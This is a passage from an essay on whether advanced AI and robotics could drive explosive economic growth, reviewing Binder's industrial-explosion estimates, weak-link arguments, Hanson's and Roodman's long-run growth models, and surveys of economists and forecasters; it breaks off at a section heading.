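*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A single ratio for all of manufacturing would not show which industries grow slowest. Industries depend on each other's output. For example, smelting aluminium takes electricity, ore and machinery, and making the machinery takes metal. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

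Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output about once a year. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers to run them. If robots could run the factories, reinvesting far more would be profitable. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds costs and delays one at a time. The table converts its results into annual growth, with doubling times in brackets.

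| What the estimate includes | Machines run today's hours | Machines run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 84% (1.1 years) | 134% (0.8 years) |
| Cost of robots and computing | 75% (1.2) | 120% (0.9) |
| Dearer minerals and fuel | 67% (1.4) | 101% (1.0) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 57% (1.5) | 80% (1.2) |
| People consume part of the output | 26% (3.0) | 38% (2.2) |

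Consumption reduces growth the most. Once Binder includes it, growth is close to the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth, and whether it passes depends on how many hours the machines run. The allowance for fuel may also be too small. In a separate calculation, an all-solar power system reduces growth from 120% to 57% before accounting for delays or consumption. If delays and consumption then reduced growth by about as much as they do in the table, a little over 20% would remain.

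However, all these figures leave out improvements in technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that adapting production methods to robots would cut the fastest doubling time to between four and eight months.

The economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too little of what factories are built from. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery and metal production can double within months, since they are now a small part of the American economy. Energy production is already large and needs a lot of equipment, so its first doubling takes four or five years and its second about two more. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

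These calculations all depend on robots that can do whatever a human worker can. Binder reports that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which are much simpler tasks than repairing a blast furnace. The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder would probably agree in part, having written that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

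### The fastest build-outs so far

Manufacturers have sometimes doubled production in a year or less, when governments or customers wanted a product badly enough.

| Build-out | Change | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft made per year, 1940–44 | About 6,000 to 96,000 | 1 year |
| US merchant ships completed per year, 1941–43 | About 1.1 to 19 million tons of capacity | 6 months |
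| China's electricity generation, 2000–10 | Slightly more than tripled | 6 years |
| China's solar capacity, 2020–24 | About 250 to 890 gigawatts | 2.2 years |
| Electric cars sold in China per year, 2020–24 | About 1.2 to 11 million | 15 months |
| Google's electricity use, 2021–25 | Up by more than 140% | About 3 years |

The American government paid for many of the wartime factories and stopped the production of civilian cars in 1942, which freed plants and workers for the war. Shipyards built thousands of cargo ships to a few standard designs. The first Liberty ship took about eight months from start to delivery, and by 1943 yards needed around six weeks. But total American output never grew by more than about 19% in a year, even though millions of people were unemployed when the country entered the war. Much of the growth in aircraft and ship production came from making less of other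 things.

Manufacturers in China also made electric cars mostly in place of petrol cars. Electric car sales there rose roughly ninefold in four years, while sales of all vehicles rose by only about a quarter. Solar is better evidence of how fast a stock of equipment can grow, because China installed the panels in addition to its existing power stations. Davidson and Hadshar also cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as products that doubled about every two years.

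East Asian industrialisation shows how fast a whole economy can grow. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) notes that China sustained growth of around 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%. China could copy technology developed elsewhere, and it had a huge supply of farm workers to move into factories. An economy at the technological frontier has neither advantage today, though robots could fill the role of those extra workers.

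Recent projects suggest that companies can build a single site much faster than they can expand everything they run. In 2024 the AI company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, and brought in gas turbines to help power them. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. By contrast, Axios' *The AI boom tests the limits of growth* (2026) reports an increase in Google's electricity use that works out at about 24% a year, even though Google is one of the richest companies in the world and the increase came during an AI boom.

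A doubling time of one year is therefore realistic for a product that everyone wants, but no economy has come close to growing that fast. Past build-outs ran short of workers, but robots can be manufactured, so full automation might allow faster growth. Past growth rates are a better guide for power supply, because power stations need so much equipment.

### Why one slow task can hold back the rest

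Robots could multiply while total output grew much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back production weak links. A car needs an engine and wheels, and extra wheels are no use without more engines. Economists call such inputs complements. The usual formula for combining them is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

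Here Y is total output, each Yᵢ is how much of one task gets done, and each aᵢ is that task's weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one task limits total output no matter how much of the others gets done.

Suppose AI takes over 90% of tasks and people keep 10%. Let A be how much of the automated work gets done and H how much of the human work, both equal to 1 at the start. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

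Y = 1 / (0.9/A + 0.1/H)

If AI raises productivity a hundredfold on its tasks and nothing else changes, output rises to 1 / (0.009 + 0.1), or 9.2 times the original. Infinitely productive AI would raise it only to 10 times. But the workers and equipment that AI frees could move to the remaining tasks. If they all did, those tasks would get ten times as much human work, and infinitely productive AI would raise output a hundredfold.

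| Complementarity | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (σ = 0.3) | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| Medium (σ = 0.5) | 10 times | 100 times |
| Weak (σ = 0.75) | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

A 2.7-fold increase over ten years is growth of about 10% a year, and a 27-fold increase is about 39% a year. So even with strong complementarity, whether growth is explosive can depend on how quickly truck drivers and accountants can learn the jobs that AI can't do.

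Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ. Estimates of how easily machines replace workers usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower because those estimates already include firms' decisions to automate more tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of American business income paid for the use of computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. We would expect this if computers were becoming abundant while everything they work with stayed scarce. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on a higher range of estimates, from 0.45 to 0.87, which partly explains why they expect larger gains.

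If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, infinitely productive AI in all the tasks that software does now, about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Infinitely productive AI in cognitive work worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than 20%. These calculations keep workers in their current tasks, but Jones and Tonetti's simulations let them move as automation spreads. If automation continues as it has across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that faster scenario, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

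The simulations start from data that are partly guesswork, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in each period. The results also depend on how soon automation happens. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because they think automation will come earlier. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

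Binder has two answers to the weak-link argument. The first is that machines can build more machines without babysitters or lawyers, so physical production can grow explosively while human services stay scarce. Binder could therefore be right without Jones and Tonetti being wrong, since Binder forecasts the quantity of goods and Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of everything people produce. The second answer is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers for that task. This is the case in the table's "everyone moves" column, and it depends on nearly the whole workforce learning the remaining task.

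### Arguments about explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. The main argument in favour is that ideas don't get used up, however many people use them. If AI can replace workers, an economy can invest in more workers as well as more machines. Doubling both roughly doubles output and also produces more ideas, which make everyone more productive. Growth would accelerate even if doubling both raised output by only a little more than 60% before counting new ideas.

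Another argument for fast growth doesn't depend on new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from 2023 prices that the computing needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. At that price, an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could build AI workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. It wouldn't grow that fast if matching the brain took ten times as much computing and prices didn't fall. Their remaining argument is that automating most tasks would cause a one-off jump, such as the hundredfold increase in the table above.

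They then judged how likely each objection was to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu's reply | Likely to block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Rules would have to hold across the world for decades | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or equipment run short | Output could first grow about a hundredfold | Unlikely |
| Automation is slow | The last tasks automated bring the largest gains | Unlikely |
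| AI is too unreliable to use unsupervised | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies would adapt | Unlikely |
| Research gets harder | More AI workers can raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human services | Output could still rise eightfold if people kept a quarter of tasks | Very unlikely |
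| Electricity and computers didn't speed up growth | Neither could replace workers in general | Very unlikely |
| Physical laws set limits | The limits are far away | Very unlikely |

Even if each objection is unlikely to block explosive growth, it can be likely that at least one will. For example, if each "unlikely" objection had a 15% chance of blocking it, each "very unlikely" one had a 5% chance, and all were independent, there would be only a 36% chance that none did. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the chance that none succeeds. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all work, and that a probability below 20% would be unreasonably low.

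*The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Matt Clancy and Besiroglu, considers whether AI that could do most or all human work would raise economic growth to ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy gave this a 10 to 20% chance, and Besiroglu gave it 65%. Clancy argued that automation is nothing new. Suppose machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, and this frees 1% of researchers to work on the rest. If discoveries also get 1% harder to make each year, the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%, much as it did during a century of automation. Growth accelerates sharply only if automation becomes much faster or covers everything.

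Besiroglu agreed, but expected both. Engineers used to design a new machine for each task and then reorganise the factory around it, whereas developers can train one AI system for many tasks by adding computing power. As thinking work gets cheaper, automating the tasks that still need people becomes more profitable. Clancy replied that a century of rising wages gave companies the same incentive to automate, but growth didn't accelerate.

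Clancy's main objection was that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor also raise some of these, such as regulation, unwritten knowledge and rivals whose uses of AI cancel each other out. Clancy added that crops take time to grow and that audiences want live performers. Besiroglu thought that enough money and intelligence would overcome many of these obstacles. He said a raw material would limit growth only if it were vital, impossible to replace and impossible to supply in, say, ten times the quantity. Clancy answered that no single bottleneck had to be decisive, and that industries that grew explosively would shrink as a share of the economy, as Cowen also argues.

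AI has done far more mental work since 2023 than most people expected, which supports Besiroglu's view of how fast automation can move. That progress is a much weaker test of Clancy's list, because most of the items on it concern physical work, law or what people want. A few years of very fast growth would also be easier to achieve than the full decade both men had in mind.

### Land, energy, materials and permits

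Land mostly limits how large an economy can get, rather than how fast it can grow. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land. If the built-up area grew in step with output, it would take 142 years to cover all habitable land at 3% annual growth, and 16 years at 30%. Land could therefore end explosive growth after a decade or two, but wouldn't prevent it. These figures consider only physical space, and people would probably object to the building long before that ran out.

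Energy supply is also far from its physical limit, because the sunlight that reaches Earth carries more than a thousand times as much energy as people use. The bigger constraint is how fast suppliers could expand. In Binder's model, energy production takes four to five years to double the first time, growing 15 to 19% a year, and about two years the second time, growing 41% a year. If each unit of output needs a fixed amount of energy, output would grow by less than 30% a year for the first few years after full automation, and could then grow by more than 30%. Even the growth during the first doubling would break records, since China's power supply grew by about 12% a year in the 2000s.

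Later growth depends on the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates this at about 1.6 years for today's solar farms, including their supply chains. If new solar farms were built using only energy from existing ones, solar power could then grow by at most 90% a year. The paper also describes a minimal system with panels that last only one year, which could double within weeks even counting the factories that make it. But this system needs types of panel that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

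Most materials would allow growth well above 30%. Mining is only about 1% of American output, so even much higher mining costs would slow the rest of the economy only slightly. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but cheap oil would largely run out by the time the economy had grown fourfold.

Of the common metals, copper would be the hardest to supply quickly enough. Almost all of the 800 million tonnes ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would take about as much again. At today's rate of 23 million tonnes a year, mining that much would take 35 years. If miners raised production by 30% every year, it would still take between eight and nine years, so the stock of equipment containing copper would grow by less than 9% a year. Manufacturers could avoid much of this limit by using aluminium, which most overhead power lines already use. Aluminium motors are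 about 1.3 times as large and heavy for the same output, which is a problem in a car but acceptable in most factories.

Permits are the only one of these limits that could easily keep growth at 3%. If officials approved only enough new power stations to add 3% to supply each year, supply would grow no faster than that, however fast robots could build. Clancy's examples include planning permission and environmental reviews for every new building. Governments could enforce such rules because factories and power lines are much harder to hide than software.

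Restrictions on robot factories would be harder to enforce worldwide than in a single country. England banned the export of much of its industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took out machines, blueprints and people for decades, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Binder argues that if one American state refused robot factories, its neighbours would build them, and that if economies doubled every year, a country two years ahead of its rival would produce four times as much. Permit requirements could therefore hold one country's growth at 3% for decades, but they would hold the world's growth at that rate only if nearly every country able to build robot factories refused to.

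## What do forecasters expect, and why do they disagree so much?

Most economists and experienced forecasters expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but to leave economic growth close to its present rate. A minority expect growth many times faster, and some think it could begin within a few years. Most of this gap remained when researchers asked both groups to assume AI would become extremely capable, so they disagree mainly about what such AI would do to the world. Each side can cite a long period of history that supports its view.

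### What economists expect from very capable AI

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a tournament on world events. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts invited completed it. People willing to spend that long on the subject may have unusual views about it.

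Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, a moderate one 47%, and the rapid one 14%. They also forecast American economic growth, both overall and under each scenario.

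| Group | Growth in 2045–49, all things considered | If AI progress is rapid | Typical range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| The public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The median participant thought growth had a 10% chance of falling below each range and a 10% chance of exceeding it. Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than a third of the usual threshold for explosive growth. Growth of 3.5% would still double the economy in 20 years instead of 28, and by 2050 Americans would produce about 25% more than the economists otherwise expect.

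The economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. They were cautious about adoption too, expecting people to be using AI in 10.1% of American work hours by 2030. The share had already reached 6.3% by mid-2026 and would pass 10.1% in 2029 if it kept rising by the same amount each year.

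The survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that economists' growth forecasts differ more because they disagree about the economic effects of rapid AI progress than because they disagree about how likely it is. Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025, writing that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. In their forecasts for the late 2020s, rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, so the difference between those two chances changes expected growth by only about 0.13 points. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gap of 1.6 points.

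The finding is less certain for the 2040s, because the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who accept the rapid scenario may still disagree about how much AI will improve over the following twenty years, and the analysis counts that as a disagreement about economics. It also treats any growth above 10% as 10%, so it can't show how far the most extreme forecasters are from everyone else.

### As important as electricity, or as farming?

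The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on that survey, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. About half of the variation in their forecasts reflected each expert's own uncertainty, and the rest reflected disagreement between experts.

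The panel compares AI with past technologies on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as farming. Level 10 is for changes as large as the rise of humans. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at level 8 and another 35% that it would be higher. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. They had been more sceptical nine months earlier, but their average rating has since risen from 7.5 to 7.9, while the experts' rose from 7.9 to 8.1.

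The scale measures importance rather than speed, but the forecast still implies a fairly quick transition, because 2040 is 18 years after the release of ChatGPT. Electric motors drove only about 5% of American factory machinery 18 years after Edison opened his first power station.

The same survey asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and costs at most five times as much as they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. People often quote these dates without the assumption, which makes AGI seem closer than the forecasts imply. Once the 20% chance that the assumption is wrong is included, the experts' figures imply a 50%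 chance of AGI by about 2057.

### An argument about one question

The panel's first report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. But the survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each description of progress as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the question in full.

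The two can differ substantially, as a blogger called titotal showed in titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks that 90% of the panel will recognise it if it happens, and that 10% will wrongly report it if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is then

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

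An expert who answered correctly would write 26%, while one who misread the question would write 20%. At least one participant admitted misreading it, so it is unclear what the average of 23% means.

The institute corrected its report but defended the question. It argued that nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress", whereas in 2030 it can count how many panellists choose each description. The researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings were based on many other questions. titotal agreed, but thought readers cared most about this one, and suggested also asking directly for the chance of rapid progress.

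Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, whereas forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until 2032. No scenario described AI progress stalling, which could have nudged participants towards expecting more. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the wording "best matching" let participants choose the slow scenario even if they expected slower progress, and that some participants thought it had already come true.

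Karger and colleagues reused the three scenarios and asked what a panel of experts would conclude, so the economists' 14% may have some of the same problems. The economists' growth forecasts are less vulnerable to them, because an economist can forecast growth under rapid progress without estimating how likely that progress is.

Wording can have much larger effects than this. Bouchard mentions a survey of AI researchers in which asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" moved the median date for human-level AI by 69 years. In a 2023 study, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes a later LEAP summary too, saying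 it made superforecasters sound more confident in AI's forecasting ability than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in this.

### What if AI progress tripled?

A small study from August 2025 separated beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects more sharply than either large survey did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters.

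They asked about "effective compute", which combines the computing power developers use with the efficiency of their methods. If a new model uses twice as much computing power, and better methods have halved the amount needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that it would rise as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace.

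The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, their answers were much closer, at 20.5% and 18%. Assuming this one test result therefore removed most of their disagreement about the speed of AI progress.

The groups also estimated the probability of four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress tripled or even rose tenfold, but a gap remained. Most experts took a tripling to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about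 whether it had arrived, but thought physical obstacles and human intervention would prevent such extreme results anyway.

A person could expect explosive growth and still think energy use is unlikely to double in a year. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, the first doubling of energy production takes four or five years. With so few participants, one or two people could also shift a median a long way, and METR warns that some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. But as in the much larger survey of economists, people who agree about AI's abilities still disagree about its effects.

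Superforecasters may have become more worried since the pilot study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that both they and the experts on the panel now think a major harmful event caused by AI is more likely than not by 2050. This forecast covers a longer period and less extreme events, so it doesn't directly contradict the pilot study.

### Two outside views

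In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin said that some thoughtful people expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while others expect growth to peak at 1,000% a year or more. These people have argued with each other at length and mostly kept their views.

Ajeya Cotra thinks forecasters disagree because each side relies on a different outside view, a forecast that starts from how similar cases turned out. The sceptics start from the past 100 to 150 years, in which the leading economies have grown by about 2% a year. During that time people gained electricity, washing machines, television and computers, and none of these raised the growth rate for long. On this view, growth would have slowed without new inventions, and AI will be the next one to keep it going. Cotra says this side also thinks it is "naivete to think that things can go crazy fast", because any plan that looks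 quick and easy leaves out obstacles its author hasn't met yet.

The other side points out that growth has sped up enormously over the past 10,000 years. They usually explain this by a feedback loop in which a larger population has more ideas, some of those ideas produce more food, and more food supports a larger population. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, they could take the place of the people in this loop. Growth would then depend on how fast factories can multiply, and there would be no special reason to expect 2%.

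The sceptics have much better data, but it comes from a single period in which no machine could replace workers in general, and the other side expects that to change. Both sides accept that the industrial revolution raised growth from well below 1% to about 2%, a change that a forecaster in 1750 would have missed by relying on the previous 150 years.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson proposed one of the best-known versions of the long view. His *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides two million years of human output into three periods of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and growth was roughly a hundred times as fast in each as in the one before. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* gives more detail.

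| Period | Time for output to double | Compared with the period before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 225,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | 250 times as fast |
| Industry so far | About 15 years | 60 times as fast |
| Industry once fully established | About 6 years | 150 times as fast |
| A fourth period, if the pattern continues | About 9 days to 3 months | 60 to 250 times as fast |

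The last row applies the earlier speed-ups to industry's doubling times. Hanson's forecasts fall near the fast end of that range, and the 2000 paper suggests a doubling time of days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the economy to switch within about a century to doubling every month or faster, with the change taking less than five years. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, compared with 11 times as large at 1,000% annual growth.

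The estimate of when the industrial period will end is based on how much output grew in each earlier period. Growth by a factor of 256 is eight doublings, which would take 120 years at 15 years each. If the industrial period lasts for about as many doublings as the hunting and farming periods did, it should end fairly soon.

The pattern rests on only two changes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. Two cases can suggest that a third is possible, but they provide very little evidence about when it would come or how fast it would be. The paper calls the suggestion weak, and Hanson admits that the data on early periods are "pretty poor". Nothing in the model depends on AI, so news about AI would not change its forecast.

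### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate periods with a single accelerating curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In its simplest form, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

g = a × Y^B

Here Y is world output, g is its growth rate, and a and B are constants that the researcher estimates from history. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is 0.5, growth doubles every time output quadruples. Whenever B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and output would become infinite after

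1 / (B × g₀) years

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. With B at 0.5 and growth at 3%, that takes 67 years. Roodman added random shocks, so that history could run ahead of the curve or behind it, and fitted the model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. The median date for infinite output was 2047. Since no economy can produce an infinite amount, the date really means that growth would become extremely fast until something outside the model stopped it.

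The curve fits recent decades badly. With B at 0.5, output would reach infinity by 2047 only if the economy had been growing by about 7% a year in 2019, more than twice the actual rate. Paul Christiano's blog post *Hyperbolic growth* shows the same problem in a list of doubling times since the year 0. World output took about 1,000 years to double, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The next doubling, which ended in 1995, took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

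An older forecast of this kind has just failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted an accelerating curve to world population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people had fewer children as they grew richer. More food no longer led to more people, which broke the feedback loop of people, ideas and food.

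Sceptics can take this as a warning about extrapolating from curves. People who expect explosive growth can reply that it explains the recent slowdown, and that AI would restore the loop because factories can build more computers even if people want few children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly argues that output could not keep doubling much faster than every 10 to 20 years without radical changes in birth rates, unless machines can substitute for human labour. It concludes that it is unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation deserves more weight.

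The ancient figures are a problem for both Hanson and Roodman. Nobody measured world output in the year 1, so historians estimate it from guesses about population and living standards. Christiano's list has output doubling over the next thousand years. If the true starting figure were twice as high, output would not have grown in that millennium, and if it were half as high, output would have doubled every 500 years. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* questions the evidence for steady acceleration. In a comment on that essay, someone who is apparently Roodman concedes that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than an informal argument.

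Hanson's and Roodman's models also differ on how much warning we would get. If Roodman is right, growth should climb for years before it becomes explosive, so the lack of any rise so far is evidence against an early explosion. If Hanson is right, growth should look steady until shortly before the change, so a century of 2% growth is what we would expect.

### How each side explains the other's mistake

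Cotra thinks the disagreement lasts partly because each side has an explanation for why the other keeps getting it wrong. Sceptics say that people have always predicted that the latest invention would transform the economy, and that the same argument would have been wrong about television or computers. A sceptic may therefore find no mistake in a detailed account of how robots could build more robots, and still not believe it.

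People who expect fast change think sceptics assume there will always be bottlenecks and then look for them. When they examine a particular bottleneck, they often find that it might bring growth down from 1,000%, but see no reason it would keep growth at 2%, or even below 10%. After enough of these discussions, they stop finding new bottlenecks persuasive. Cotra sympathises with this side and warns that this description may not be perfectly balanced.

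Both explanations are right about some cases. Forecasts of self-driving cars were too optimistic for decades, for the sort of reason sceptics give, while forecasts of AI in mathematics were far too pessimistic. But people can also use either explanation to dismiss an argument without finding a flaw in it, and then more discussion does little good.

Wiblin asked why the two sides don't meet in the middle. One reason is that hardly anyone finds the middle plausible. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of 2.3% and a 10% chance to growth of 1,000% has an average forecast of 102%, even though they give that rate no chance. When people like this become less certain, they change the odds they give to two very different futures. A survey's median can hide those odds, since it would be 2.3% whether everyone gave explosive growth a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

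People who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down can want the same thing, but support opposite policies largely because they disagree about what will happen without those policies. Cotra notes that those who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People worried about catastrophe may expect everything to change within five years or less, and would like it to take ten.

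### How have recent forecasts done?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The results in the table come from Todd, who includes some personal forecasts.

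| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| **Capability:** length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in spring 2026 |
| **Capability:** AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
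| **Revenue:** OpenAI and Anthropic combined, at an annual rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Adoption:** share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Wider change:** GDP and employment | No large effect by now (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The second forecast was out of date almost immediately. LEAP participants' median forecasts were between three and four hours in a survey that closed on 11 May 2026, but three days earlier METR had published a result of three hours and six minutes for a new Anthropic model.

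Some forecasts were accurate, and others may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills and about 13 too low on a test of using a computer. Todd's median forecast was that the leading AI companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, but in October Todd thought it might be lower, though still within the forecast's range of uncertainty.

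Older forecasts show a similar bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three earlier tests of AI. The institute has also scored 38 short-term questions from a tournament it held in 2022. *Assessing near term accuracy in the existential risk*, a summary of the results, says that the two groups were about equally accurate and did much better than educated members of the public. Both underestimated AI but overestimated improvements in climate technology. So they did not expect too little change in general, and the technology they overestimated is one that companies have to manufacture and install.

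Because the groups were equally accurate, we also can't use their records to choose between the pilot study's estimates of above 18% and below 0.5%. Neither group has a record of forecasting events so extreme.

Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI will improve very quickly from the prediction that it will transform the world. He writes that people in the industry have clearly been right about the improvement, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. But few of them expected disruption by 2026. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and it has. Both sides expected growth to look ordinary in 2026, so ordinary growth that year doesn't favour either side.

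The results for revenue and adoption are more informative, because people are paying for AI and using it sooner than forecasters expected. But the amounts are still small. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about a thousandth of the world's output, and it could grow tenfold without visibly affecting economic growth. So the forecasts with a good record are mostly about how capable AI will become, while the surveys suggest that forecasters disagree mostly about what effects that will have.

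### How far apart are the people who expect an explosion?

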